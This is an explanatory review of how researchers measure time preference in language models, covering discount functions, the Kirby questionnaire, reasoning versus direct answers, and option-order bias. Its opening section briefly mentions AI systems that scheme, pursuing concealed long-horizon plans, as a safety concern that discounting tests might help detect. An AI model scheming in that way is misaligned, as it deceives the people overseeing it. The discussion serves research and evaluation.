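# How prompts, framing and language change the time preferences measured in language models

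## How time preference is measured in people and in language models

Time preference is how much less (or more) someone values an outcome because it comes later. Economists and psychologists measure it through intertemporal choices, in which the options differ in size and timing, such as $40 today or $55 in two months. Since 2023, researchers have given choices like these to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want to know whether a model can stand in for human survey respondents, and others what a model will do when it advises people or acts for them on decisions whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

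Results so far conflict. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models of that period, and the three that passed a check of basic competence at the task all discounted the future more steeply than people do. By contrast, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discounting three to eight times less steep than in human controls. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found all seven of the newer models they tested patient when asked plainly. The studies used different models, which may explain some of the difference, but they also used different amounts, delays, wording and scoring, any of which can change the result.

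The disagreement matters for AI safety because a measured discount rate could be mistaken for evidence of how far ahead a trained model's goals extend. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that a myopic system, one that weighs only near outcomes, poses different risks from a system able to scheme (pursue a concealed plan) over long horizons. A short questionnaire that distinguished the two would be very useful, but its results would have to reflect the model rather than the wording of the questions. Even then, a choice between two hypothetical sums of money would be weak evidence of the model's goals.

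### Discount functions

A discount function converts an amount A that arrives after some delay into a present value V. The standard one in economics is exponential and goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1937 model of discounted utility:

V = A/(1 + δ)^t

Here t is the delay in years and δ is the annual discount rate. The formula reverses compound interest, so at δ = 0.1, $110 in a year has a present value of $100. At δ = 2, a dollar in a year has a present value of 33 cents. The discount factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps after a given delay. For one year it equals 1/(1 + δ), so a patient chooser has a low discount rate and a high discount factor.

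An exponential discounter is consistent over time. Adding the same extra wait to both options shrinks their present values in the same proportion, so the choice does not change. People's answers do not fit this well. *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019), a study of software developers that also reviews the measurement methods, recounts an experiment that Richard Thaler published in 1981. Thaler asked students what later sum would be exactly as attractive as $15 now. The table gives the median answers and the rates they imply.

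| Delay | Sum as good as $15 now | Implied δ (per year) | Implied k (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30 | 15 | 0.011 |
| 1 year | $60 | 3 | 0.0082 |
| 3 years | $100 | 0.88 | 0.0052 |

If the students had discounted exponentially, the δ column would hold one number three times. It falls seventeenfold. (With continuous compounding, which Becker and colleagues use, the same three answers come out as 277%, 139% and 63% a year, so a bare percentage means little without its formula.) The last column belongs to the hyperbolic function, the usual choice in psychology:

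V = A/(1 + kD)

D is the delay in days and k is the discount rate per day. A higher k means less patience. Under this function, value drops quickly at first and then more slowly. The answers from Thaler's students do not fit it perfectly either, but their k falls only by about half over a range where δ falls far more.

Hyperbolic discounters can reverse their preference between two rewards when both are delayed by the same amount. Suppose someone with k = 0.01 chooses between $50 today and $60 in 30 days. The $60 has a present value of 60/1.3, or about $46, so this person takes the $50. If both rewards come a year later, the $50 is worth 50/4.65, or about $10.75, and the $60 is worth 60/4.95, or about $12.12, so the same person with the same k prefers to wait for the $60.

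The quasi-hyperbolic function gets such reversals from a single extra parameter. An immediate reward keeps its full value, V = A, while for every delayed reward

V = β × A/(1 + δ)^t

with β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.8 a reward loses a fifth of its value as soon as it is not immediate, and from then on it declines exponentially. Economists call this one-off penalty present bias. *Four days later in Cincinnati*, a paper on longitudinal tests of hyperbolic discounting, credits the function to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and its popularity to later work by Laibson and by O'Donoghue and Rabin. (Economists often write δ in this formula for the yearly discount factor instead of the rate.) Present bias also affects how researchers design their questions. If the sooner option arrives in a month instead of today, β multiplies both sides and drops out of the comparison, which is why Goli and Singh started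 theirs a month from now.

Human studies don't provide a fixed baseline. Becker and colleagues cite a large review in which the annual rates reported for people ran from below zero to infinity, with most between 0% and 500%. The reviewers called this "spectacular disagreement". Part of the disagreement comes from the method. People show lower rates when they fill in the matching sum themselves, as Thaler's students did, than when they pick between two options, and they show higher rates when the options offered imply very high rates. Whether a model is more or less patient than humans therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. The controls that Rios-Sialer and colleagues use have k ≈ 0.013, which makes a dollar in half a year worth about 30 cents now. The human studies that Goli and Singh use all have δ below 1, which makes the same dollar worth more than 70 cents. A model that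 valued it at 50 cents would look patient compared with the first group and impatient compared with the second.

### Three ways of asking

One way to measure time preference is with a grid of paired choices. Goli and Singh fixed the sooner option at 1,000 tokens in one month. The later option came 1 to 36 months after that, and its size depended on an annual interest rate between 5% and 200%. With a gap of 12 months and a rate of 50%, it was 1,500 tokens. Nine gaps and seven rates make 63 cells, each a separate question. A chooser with an annual discount factor (δ) of 0.6 and no noise would wait in every cell that pays 75% or more and refuse to wait in every cell that pays 50% or less, so the boundary between waiting and refusing gives a range for δ.

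Ross and colleagues used a similar design with 217 settings. They asked each model to choose between an immediate sum of $0 to $1,000 and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, and repeated each question 100 times. For each delay, they looked for the immediate sum at which the model chose each option half the time, then fitted a hyperbola to those points. To pass their competence check, a model had to value the $1,000 less as the delay grew and prefer some money to none. Six of the nine models failed, so much of the early evidence may not support a discount curve.

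The second instrument, the Kirby questionnaire, comes from a 1999 study of heroin users by Kirby, Petry and Bickel. It has 27 choices between money today and more money later, with delays from 7 to 186 days and later sums from $25 to $85. Every item has an indifference rate, the k at which the two options are worth exactly the same. To find it, set the sooner sum equal to the present value of the later one:

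sooner = later/(1 + k × delay)

and solve for k:

k = (later/sooner − 1)/delay

For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, the formula gives (55/54 − 1)/117 = 0.0185/117 ≈ 0.00016. For $11 today or $30 in 7 days, it gives (30/11 − 1)/7 = 1.727/7 ≈ 0.25. Someone who waits four months for one extra dollar has a k below 0.00016, and someone who won't wait a week to nearly triple the money has a k above 0.25. These values are the ends of the questionnaire's scale, so it can't estimate k more precisely for anyone outside them.

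A price list, the third instrument, puts the choices in order so that one option steadily worsens and the respondent switches once. In the version by Coller and Williams, which Becker and colleagues describe, participants see 15 rows. Each row offers $500 in one month or $500 plus some extra in three months, and the extra differs from row to row. The row where a participant changes sides gives the rate. (When Coller and Williams also told participants the interest rates that the rows implied, the measured discount rates fell significantly. People are sensitive to presentation here too.)

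Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave language models an eight-row list of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked only for the number of the row at which the model would first switch to the later option. Each row corresponds to a discount factor, ranging from 0.62 to 0.95. This method is quick and leaves little to interpret, but it relies on a single digit. A model that habitually produces the same digit will still get a plausible discount factor, and the habit can't be detected from one answer. In the study, some models returned the same number on every trial, while others gave varied answers.

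### From 27 answers to one k

The Kirby questionnaire offers more protection because its items overlap. Its 27 choices form nine groups of three, and the items in each group have almost the same indifference rate but different reward sizes. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, a study that used the questionnaire with human volunteers, gives one such group as an example: $19 now or $25 in 53 days (small), $40 now or $55 in 62 days (medium), and $55 now or $75 in 61 days (large). All three have an indifference rate of about 0.006. Each reward size therefore has nine items, with indifference rates from 0.00016 to 0.25. Comparing the sizes also lets researchers see the magnitude effect, the human tendency to discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

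Researchers score each ladder separately. A perfectly consistent respondent takes the money today on the low rungs, where waiting pays badly, and the later sum on the high rungs, where it pays well. The respondent's k lies between the values at the last rung where they take the money today and the first where they wait. *Temporal discounting in major depressive disorder*, a clinical study with amounts in pounds, gives an example. A participant takes £14 today over £25 in 19 days, so k is above 0.041. The same participant chooses £35 in 13 days over £15 today, so k is below 0.10. The score is the geometric mean of the two bounds, √(0.041 × 0.10) ≈ 0.064. The scale covers a factor of about 1,500, so the top rungs would dominate an ordinary average. For the same reason, researchers usually analyse the logarithm of k. The respondent's overall k is the geometric mean of the values from the three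 ladders.

Real answers rarely all fit a single discount rate, k. For example, no k fits someone who takes the later sum on one rung, today's money on the next and the later sum again on the one after. The scorer then counts how many choices each candidate rate reproduces and keeps the rate that reproduces the most, or the geometric mean if several tie. The consistency score is the share of choices that the best rate reproduces, so one stray answer in 27 gives 26/27, or 96%. Researchers often discard respondents who score below a cut-off, which was 80% in the food study.

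Even random answers get a consistency score above one half, because the scorer picks the discount rate after seeing them. On a ladder of nine questions, either "always today" or "always later" must match at least five answers. A high score can also mislead, because a respondent who takes the later sum all 27 times, for whatever reason, is perfectly consistent and gets the lowest discount rate on the scale. Some researchers therefore also report the share of later choices, which involves no discount function.

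The seven models that Ozer and Nti tested had median k values between 0.0003 and 0.006 on this instrument when asked plainly. Whether these values reflect a trait depends on how stable they are, and human retest studies provide a standard for comparison. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites test-retest correlations from Kirby's own work of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) pooled 39 samples from 30 publications and found a correlation of 0.67, with no significant drift in the average. Individual studies can find lower correlations, such as the 0.51 for the Kirby questionnaire in *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, which studied 97 people who reported through their phones. These correlations show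 that people keep their rank relative to one another moderately well. A single model has no rank, so the nearest equivalents are whether several models keep their order from one prompt to another and whether one model's k stays stable under changes that ought to be irrelevant.

### Fitting noisy choices

The same respondent may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A random-utility model handles this by assuming that the chooser values each option and then picks with some error. Let S and L be the present values of the sooner and the later option. Goli and Singh take over a form from experimental economics:

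P(sooner) = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ))

The parameter μ measures the noise in the choices. As it approaches zero, the chooser always takes the more valuable option, and as it grows, the choice approaches 50/50. Suppose δ = 1 and the question is 1,000 tokens in one month or 1,500 tokens in 13 months. The later option comes a year after the sooner one, so its value is halved to 750, compared with 1,000 for the sooner one. With μ = 0.1 the chooser takes the sooner option about 95% of the time, and with μ = 1 only 57% of the time. To estimate δ and μ, the researcher finds the values that make a set of real choices most probable.

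Taking logarithms shows where the estimate of δ comes from. The log-odds of choosing the sooner option are

(1/μ) × [ln(sooner amount/later amount) + t × ln(1 + δ)]

where t is the gap in years. How strongly the choices respond to the amounts gives μ. How strongly they respond to the delay, compared with their response to the amounts, gives δ. A chooser who ignores the amounts has no δ in this model, however impatient the answers look, and Goli and Singh left GPT-3.5 out of their estimates for that reason.

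Some of the noise in a language model's answers comes from the way it generates text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a score, the logit, for every token it might write next, and the software then draws one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(logit/temperature). When the temperature is set near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token, and higher settings spread the probability more evenly across tokens. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this procedure is exactly a random-utility model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. Their experiments concern financial risk and limit the model to a one-token answer. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each token of the reasoning is also drawn at random.

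The μ that a researcher estimates for a model depends partly on a setting the researcher chose. A utility representation also doesn't guarantee a stable preference, because the logits exist for any prompt and can shift when the prompt is reworded. In the risk experiments, Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it.

A single noise term also combines different failings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates discounting from limited planning, in which the agent never considers distant consequences, and adds terms for imprecise choice, a habit of repeating actions, and lapses. The distinction between discounting and limited planning matters because an agent that overlooks the later payment takes the sooner one, just as a steep discounter would.

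### When the respondent is a language model

Language models do not receive the money they choose, so their choices are hypothetical. This is less of a problem in human studies, because people seem to treat hypothetical rewards much like real ones. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, which used the 27 choices with college students, cites evidence that people discount the two at similar rates. That evidence does not carry over to language models, because a person who imagines $55 knows from experience what it can buy and what waiting is like, while a model has no expenses to meet during the delay.

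The model also starts each query with only the conversation the researcher sends, so its answers to separate queries are independent, unlike a person's successive answers. Goli and Singh used this to deal with models that sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences. They opened every query with an instruction and a ready-made reply in which the model agreed to take part. This produces usable data, but it measures only the choices a model makes after it has accepted the role of a survey participant. Ozer and Nti instead put all 27 Kirby items into one conversation, so the model's input included the other items when it answered each one. Some of the consistency in such a set may come from the model matching its own earlier answers.

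A hundred independent samples from GPT-4 under one prompt all come from the same distribution, so they are not equivalent to responses from a hundred different people. The narrow confidence interval they produce applies only to that model and that prompt, and does not include the variation that a different wording would bring.

A model may have learned the Kirby items and their typical answers from its training data. The items have been in print since 1999, and many papers quote them word for word, often with the scoring. Ozer and Nti guarded against this by multiplying the dollar amounts by 1.3 in half of their administrations. This changes the numbers but keeps the ratio of the later sum to the sooner one, so k stays the same. It is a sensible precaution against recall of particular items, but it does little against a model that recognises the general type of test and has learned which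 answer counts as self-controlled.

Last, the prompt may not specify who receives the reward. Goli and Singh told the model to assume it was a survey participant "paid in tokens". The price list that Mazyaki and colleagues used asks which option "you" would prefer. The model could answer as an AI, as a typical person or on behalf of the user, and the sensible answer depends on which role it takes. In a pilot by Ozer and Nti that collected only one response per condition, Alibaba's model Qwen chose the later sum on all 27 Kirby items, with the explanation that an "AI has no immediate financial need or subjective time preference." Standard scoring gives those answers perfect consistency and the lowest k on the scale, as it would for an extremely patient person, even though the model had no time preference to report according to its own explanation.

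## Answering at once or reasoning first

A language model can answer a choice question with a single token, or it can write out its reasoning first. The same model often looks more or less patient depending on which the researcher asks for. Goli and Singh showed this in the first large study of time preference in language models, which later appeared in *Marketing Science*. OpenAI has since replaced the two models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the discount rates are mostly of historical interest, but the checks that Goli and Singh ran before estimating any rate are still useful.

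### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Goli and Singh asked the models their 63 questions in 22 languages, using GPT to translate them. Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger sum later. The later sum was based on one of seven annual interest rates (5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or 200%) and ranged from 1,004 tokens after one extra month to 27,000 after three extra years. GPT-3.5 answered every question 100 times in each language, while GPT-4, which cost about 30 times as much to run, answered 10 times. The sooner option came first in half of the queries, to balance out any habit of picking the first option. Every query began with the edited reply in which the model agrees to take part.

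In the direct version, Goli and Singh asked the model to answer "(1)" or "(2)" and told it there was no need to explain. In the reasoning version, which they ran only on GPT-4, they told it to think step by step and explain its decision. They then used a second query to ask GPT-4 which option it had chosen.

GPT-3.5 took the later option in 22% of its answers. GPT-4 took it in 16% when it answered directly and in 34.5% when it reasoned first. Several human studies with dollars or Danish kroner put the annual discount rate δ at about 0.3 or lower. A person with δ = 0.3 who chose without random error would take the later option at four of the seven interest rates, or 57% of the questions.

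These shares make GPT-3.5 look slightly more patient than GPT-4, but they don't show whether either model weighed the two options against each other. Goli and Singh therefore checked whether a larger later sum made each model more likely to wait, as any standard discount function (exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic) implies it should. It did for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 chose the later option about equally often at 5% interest and at 200%. In a regression that held the language and the delay fixed, adding 1,000 tokens to the later sum changed GPT-3.5's probability of waiting by a tenth of a percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

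To test whether GPT-3.5 could compare two numbers, Goli and Singh gave it choices in which both sums arrived on the same date, such as 1,000 or 1,041 tokens in two months. It picked the larger sum 74% of the time, and somewhat more often when the difference was bigger. They concluded that its preferences were lexicographic, meaning that the amount mattered only when the dates were the same.

GPT-3.5 fits the label "lexicographic" only loosely. A strictly lexicographic chooser would never pick the later option and would always pick the larger of two sums on the same date. GPT-3.5 picked the later option 22% of the time and failed to pick the larger same-date sum 26% of the time. Goli and Singh allow for this with a probabilistic definition, under which the amounts must affect the odds of choosing an option when the dates are the same but not when they differ. Still, a model that compared the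 amounts half the time and guessed otherwise would also pick the larger same-date sum about 75% of the time. No discount rate fits these answers, however they are best described.

For GPT-4 they could estimate one. They pooled the languages into two groups by grammar, and the 95% confidence intervals for δ ran from 1.7 to 2.2 across the groups for direct answers, and from 1.2 to 1.5 for reasoned ones. A token a year away was thus worth about a third of a token now when GPT-4 answered directly, and a little over 0.4 when it reasoned. In the human studies it would have been worth more than half. (Paying in dollars or kroner instead of tokens left δ above 1 as well.)

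After reasoning, GPT-4 chose to wait 34.5% of the time, up from 16%. Its choices also followed the interest rate more closely, so it was distinguishing better between good and bad offers. More random answers could also have moved the share towards 50%, but they would not have followed the interest rate more closely.

### How written reasoning changes the answer

A model generates each token from all the text before it. When it answers directly, that text is only the question and the instructions. When it reasons first, the text also includes the considerations it has just listed. The probability that it chooses the later option is then an average over all the explanations it might have written:

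P(later) = Σ P(explanation | question) × P(later | question, explanation)

Suppose 60% of a model's explanations focus on urgent needs, and the model chooses to wait 10% of the time after those. The other 40% focus on the return from waiting, and it chooses to wait 70% of the time after those. Overall, it chooses to wait in 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 34% of cases. Nothing in the way the model works requires it to choose to wait equally often when it answers directly.

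Goli and Singh translated all 13,860 of GPT-4's explanations into English and analysed them with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. The method produced four groups. They merged two of these and labelled the resulting three topics risk and uncertainty, opportunity cost (what else one could do with the tokens), and urgent needs. As the delay grew, the share of the explanations about risk rose and the share about opportunity cost fell, while the share about urgent needs stayed the same. As the interest rate rose, the share about opportunity cost fell and the share about urgent needs rose, while the share about risk stayed flat.

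Both shifts make sense as arguments, since more can go wrong in three years than in two months. At 200% interest it is hard to claim that the tokens would earn more elsewhere, so an urgent need is one of the few reasons left to take them early. The topic labels are rough, though. The typical words of the risk topic include "risk" and "uncertainty" but also "receive", "month" and "option". The topic shares also add up to one, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. Goli and Singh didn't test whether editing the explanations changed the choices, so the topics show what GPT-4 wrote before choosing, but not how much it affected the choice. They recommend using the method to generate hypotheses to test on people, and advise against using it to measure preferences.

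### The decision-boundary method

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the 27 choices of the Kirby questionnaire to compare direct and reasoned answers in two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters). For direct answers, the model replied "now" or "later". For reasoned answers, it first wrote up to 200 tokens. Each model answered once as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, and once as a heroin user in outpatient treatment, with details taken from the patients in Kirby's study. The software always picked the most probable token, so every answer was repeatable.

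A single Kirby item shows only whether k is above or below one value. Rios-Sialer and colleagues held the sooner sum and the delay fixed and searched for the smallest later sum the model would choose. They raised the later sum when the model took the money today and lowered it when the model chose to wait, halving the remaining range each time until they had found this sum to the dollar. They capped the later sum at 20 times the sooner sum. Suppose a model is offered $20 today or a larger sum in 7 days and starts choosing the larger sum at $55. Its k on that item is (55/20 − 1)/7 = 0.25. If it still takes the $20 when the later sum is $400, its k is above 19/7, or about 2.7.

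Someone with a single discount rate would get the same k from all 27 searches. The table gives the number of searches that found a flip point, and the median and highest k from those searches.

| Model | Persona | Answer | Flip points found (of 27) | Median k | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Stable job | Direct | 26 | 0.018 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B | Stable job | Reasoned | 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
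| Qwen3-4B | Heroin user | Direct | 24 | 0.033 | 1.249 |
| Qwen3-4B | Heroin user | Reasoned | 3 | 0.117 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stable job | Direct | 8 | 0.057 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stable job | Reasoned | 12 | 0.046 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-8B | Heroin user | Direct | 9 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3-8B | Heroin user | Reasoned | 13 | 0.012 | 0.238 |

The first row shows how little the ordinary score can reveal. On the standard questionnaire, Qwen3-4B with the stable job had a k of 0.0025 and a consistency of 89%, so it looks patient and fairly consistent. But the median k of its flip points is seven times as high, and the highest is 36 times the median, so no single discount rate comes close to describing them.

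Rios-Sialer and colleagues also treat it as a flaw in the models that one extra dollar can reverse a choice. This is weaker evidence of a problem than the spread between items, because when the software always picks the most probable token, even a perfectly coherent chooser would switch abruptly at some amount.

Reasoning made the 4B model much less likely to choose the later payment. With the stable job, the number of flip points fell from 26 to 10. In the transcripts, the model kept choosing money today because it provides "immediate access", even when the choice was between $19 today and $380 in 53 days. It also chose $31 today over $620 in a week, having cited possible inflation as a reason at a lower offer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this present bias, but steep discounting of every delay would look the same here, because the sooner option on the Kirby questionnaire is always paid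 today. Reasoning had made GPT-4 more responsive to the amounts, but in Qwen3-4B it produced a result closer to GPT-3.5's failure.

The evidence that reasoning made the 8B model more patient is weaker. It comes from the heroin persona, with which the reasoning model chose the delayed reward on 22 of the 27 original questions. Its explanations used the language of recovery, in which putting off a reward is good practice for someone in treatment. Kirby's actual patients, however, discounted about twice as steeply as the controls. Reasoning barely changed the median k with the stable job, but the median k among the flip points rose with the heroin persona, which suggests less patience.

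Those medians need care because they leave out every search that failed to find a flip point. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing flip point as a sign of extreme impatience. The transcripts support that for the 4B model, but it can't be generally true for the 8B model. Under the heroin persona with reasoning, the 8B model took today's money on only 5 of the original questions, yet 14 flip points were missing, so at least 9 of these belong to questions where it had agreed to wait for the original sum. A flip point can also be missing because the model waits even when it gains nothing by waiting. In one transcript, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today and gave impulse control as the reason.

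In some transcripts the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. Offered $14 today or $280 in 19 days, Qwen3-4B, answering as the heroin user, wrote that it would prefer the $14 and then answered "later". When the choice was between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days, it gave almost the same argument for today's money at $924 and at $925, but switched to "later" at $925. The final token depends on the question as well as the explanation, and here the extra dollar seems to have tipped a close decision. In the $14 case, the answer was more sensible than the argument before it.

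### Models trained to reason

The Qwen3 models in this experiment reasoned briefly because the prompt told them to. Newer models are trained to reason at length before they answer, and in many the user can switch this thinking mode on or off. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes on tests of rational choice. Thinking made the models more consistent with the standard axioms, such as transitivity (if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C). It also made their choices between a gamble and a sure sum follow expected value closely, whereas without thinking those choices often hardly responded to it.

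Choices over time didn't improve in the same way. Tak and colleagues offered small sums with delays of up to 180 days and fitted the probability of waiting as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. A model is indifferent where the probability is one half. If it dislikes delay (b₁ below zero) and likes money (b₂ above zero), the premium that keeps it indifferent rises with the delay, at a rate of −b₁/b₂. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode the premium fell, as if a longer wait needed less compensation. Most of the other models, including several in thinking mode, also lacked the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B had it in both modes, but switching thinking on changed the premiums it required, so even there the estimated discounting depended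 on the mode.

One explanation for the difference between risk and time is that expected value is an obvious default for a reasoning model, which can calculate it from the probabilities and amounts in the question. To calculate present value, the model also needs a discount rate, which the question doesn't give. Buchanan and Foster similarly argue that analysis can't settle the trade-off when goals conflict in economic choices generally, so a model can reason well and still have no stable preference.

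Reasoning models seem to follow the prompt better. Of the 12 models that Mazyaki and colleagues tested, only the two with built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, clearly changed their price-list answers when told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Another prompt told the models to think step by step without showing the steps. A model without a separate reasoning stage has no room to do this, because its reply has to be a single number.

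For larger and more recent models, the best evidence comes from another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, in which 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the later sum 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the share rose from 81% to 100%. Both models responded to the size of the reward, unlike GPT-3.5. Waiting the extra nine and a half years earns a return of about 18% a year for $100,000 and about 33% for $300,000. GPT-4, with its δ of 1.2 or more, would have refused both later sums.

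That is a large change in three years of models, although the sums, delays and wording changed too. The change also doesn't show how much reasoning contributed, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking modes only in three small Qwen3 models. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B took the later option 97% of the time in thinking mode and 99% in non-thinking mode, but both figures are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference.

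### Does reasoning uncover a preference or build one?

GPT-4's δ was lower when it reasoned first than when it answered directly, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Random error alone can't account for the difference. If GPT-4 had a fixed discount rate and its direct answers varied randomly around it, reasoning would have reduced that variation and left δ unchanged.

The direct answers could also have a systematic bias that reasoning corrects. Buchanan and Foster compare one-token answers to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, associative human judgement. On this view, the reasoned answers are the better guide to what the model prefers, and GPT-4's greater sensitivity to the interest rate supports it. But if reasoning removed a single bias common to all 22 languages, their order should stay roughly the same, and Goli and Singh found that it changed considerably. In the Qwen3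 models, the effect of reasoning depended on the kind of story the model told, which was about access to cash in one case and recovery from addiction in another. It seems more likely that the models build an answer from familiar material as they reason than that they uncover one they already had.

Some of the effect may also come from arithmetic. In the price-list study by Coller and Williams, people discounted less when they saw the interest rates their choices implied. A model that works out the annual return in its reasoning has the same information. It may then choose the later sum because the return is higher than any bank account pays, which is a sound reason but has little to do with how much the model values the future.

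Reasoning aloud changes human choices as well. Goli and Singh cite several experiments that show this, including a 1991 paper by Wilson and Schooler subtitled "introspection can reduce the quality of preferences and decisions". They therefore warn against comparing GPT-4's reasoned discount rates directly with human studies in which people only picked an option. The model's direct answers are not fully comparable with those studies either, because a person who picks an option without explaining may still have thought about it for a while, which a model limited to one token cannot do.

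## Option order, labels and answer scales

When a model answers a choice question with one token, the token is usually a label such as "A" or "(1)", which the researcher then matches to a payment. Many models favour a particular label or position in the list, and this option-order bias directly affects the measured discount rate.

### How a habit becomes a discount rate

A model that answers "A" to every question on a Kirby questionnaire can get either the highest or the lowest k on the scale, depending on the option order. Its answers are perfectly consistent in both cases. If today's money is always option A, the model takes the sooner sum all 27 times and gets a k of about 0.25, whereas if the later sum is always option A, it waits all 27 times and gets about 0.00016.

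If a researcher pools the answers from both versions, the always-A model will have waited 50% of the time. This is easy to mistake for indifference, but an indifferent person would start waiting if the later sum went up, while the model would stay at 50% whatever the sums were. The geometric mean of the two k values wouldn't look odd either, since it is about 0.006, roughly half the k of Kirby's human controls.

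*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers how much a model would pay for extra features from its choices, found that Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. The larger Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option less strongly, and GPT-4o showed little or no such preference.

A partial lean does subtler damage. Suppose that listing an option first multiplies the odds that the model picks it by R, and that the sooner option always comes first. In the random-utility model with noise μ, the model is then equally likely to pick either option when

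later sum/sooner sum = (1 + δ)^t × R^μ

With R = 10 and μ = 0.1, the last factor is 1.26, so the later sum has to be 26% larger than it would without the bias, however long the delay. This raises the apparent δ more when the delay is shorter. A model with a true δ of 0.3 would appear to have a δ of 0.40 on three-year questions, 0.64 on one-year questions and nearly 20 on one-month questions. Discount rates that fall with the delay are the usual evidence for hyperbolic discounting or present bias, but here a constant bias toward the first option produces them in a model that discounts exponentially.

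### Letters, positions and close decisions

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that researchers disagree about whether the bias comes from an option's letter or its position. The two coincide in an ordinary list, where A is also first. Researchers also haven't settled whether the bias favours early or late options. Human survey respondents tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, but a language model neither reads nor hears in the human sense.

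Recent models often show only a small overall bias towards the first or second option. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models choose between two persuaders presented in random order. Twelve of them chose the first persuader between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three (Gemma-27B, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2) chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

A share near 50% is less reassuring than it looks, though. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove an identity that explains why. Ask every question in both orders. If the model sticks with the same option, it answers "A" once and "B" once, so this question adds nothing to an overall lean. Only the questions on which its choice flips can do that. With two options, the identity comes down to

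share of "A" answers − 1/2 = flip rate × (share of flips that stay on "A" − 1/2)

A model that answers "A" 60% of the time might flip on 20% of the questions when the options are swapped, always staying on "A", or it might flip on 60% of them and stay on "A" in two thirds of those cases. A model that flips on every question, staying on "A" half the time and on "B" half the time, has a balanced 50% rate of "A" answers.

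Ok and colleagues measured flips in 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks whose questions have correct answers. More accurate models flipped much less (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster found that in financial choices, which have no correct answer, the effect of position showed up in the choice only when the two options were close in value. This is a problem for measuring discount rates, because the choices near indifference determine k.

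### The 30-model deadline test

In the largest test of order effects on choices over time, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Some prompts gave no deadline, and others told the model to choose whatever brought the greatest benefit within a stated time, from one month to 50 years. The options were labelled a/b or x/y, either could come first, and the scenario had eight wordings. Combining the ten deadline conditions, three larger sums, two label pairs, two orders and eight wordings gave 960 prompts per model.

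With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the early option, $20,000, arrives in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore count it as the right answer for those deadlines and call the share of right answers "coherence". Unlike most discounting questions, these have a right answer, because a very patient model and a very impatient one should both take the $20,000.

The table shows how often four of the models chose the late sum and how often they gave the same answer in both orders. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of Qwen3-4B without a thinking mode, and Qwen3-4B ran with its thinking mode off.

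| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 98% | 96% / 92% | 94% / 92% | 88% / 92% |
| 1 year | 55% / 23% | 47% / 6% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 2 years | 82% / 65% | 50% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1% / 98% |
| 5 years | 92% / 83% | 53% / 6% | 0% / 100% | 3% / 94% |
| 10 years | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 years | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 98% | 82% / 73% |

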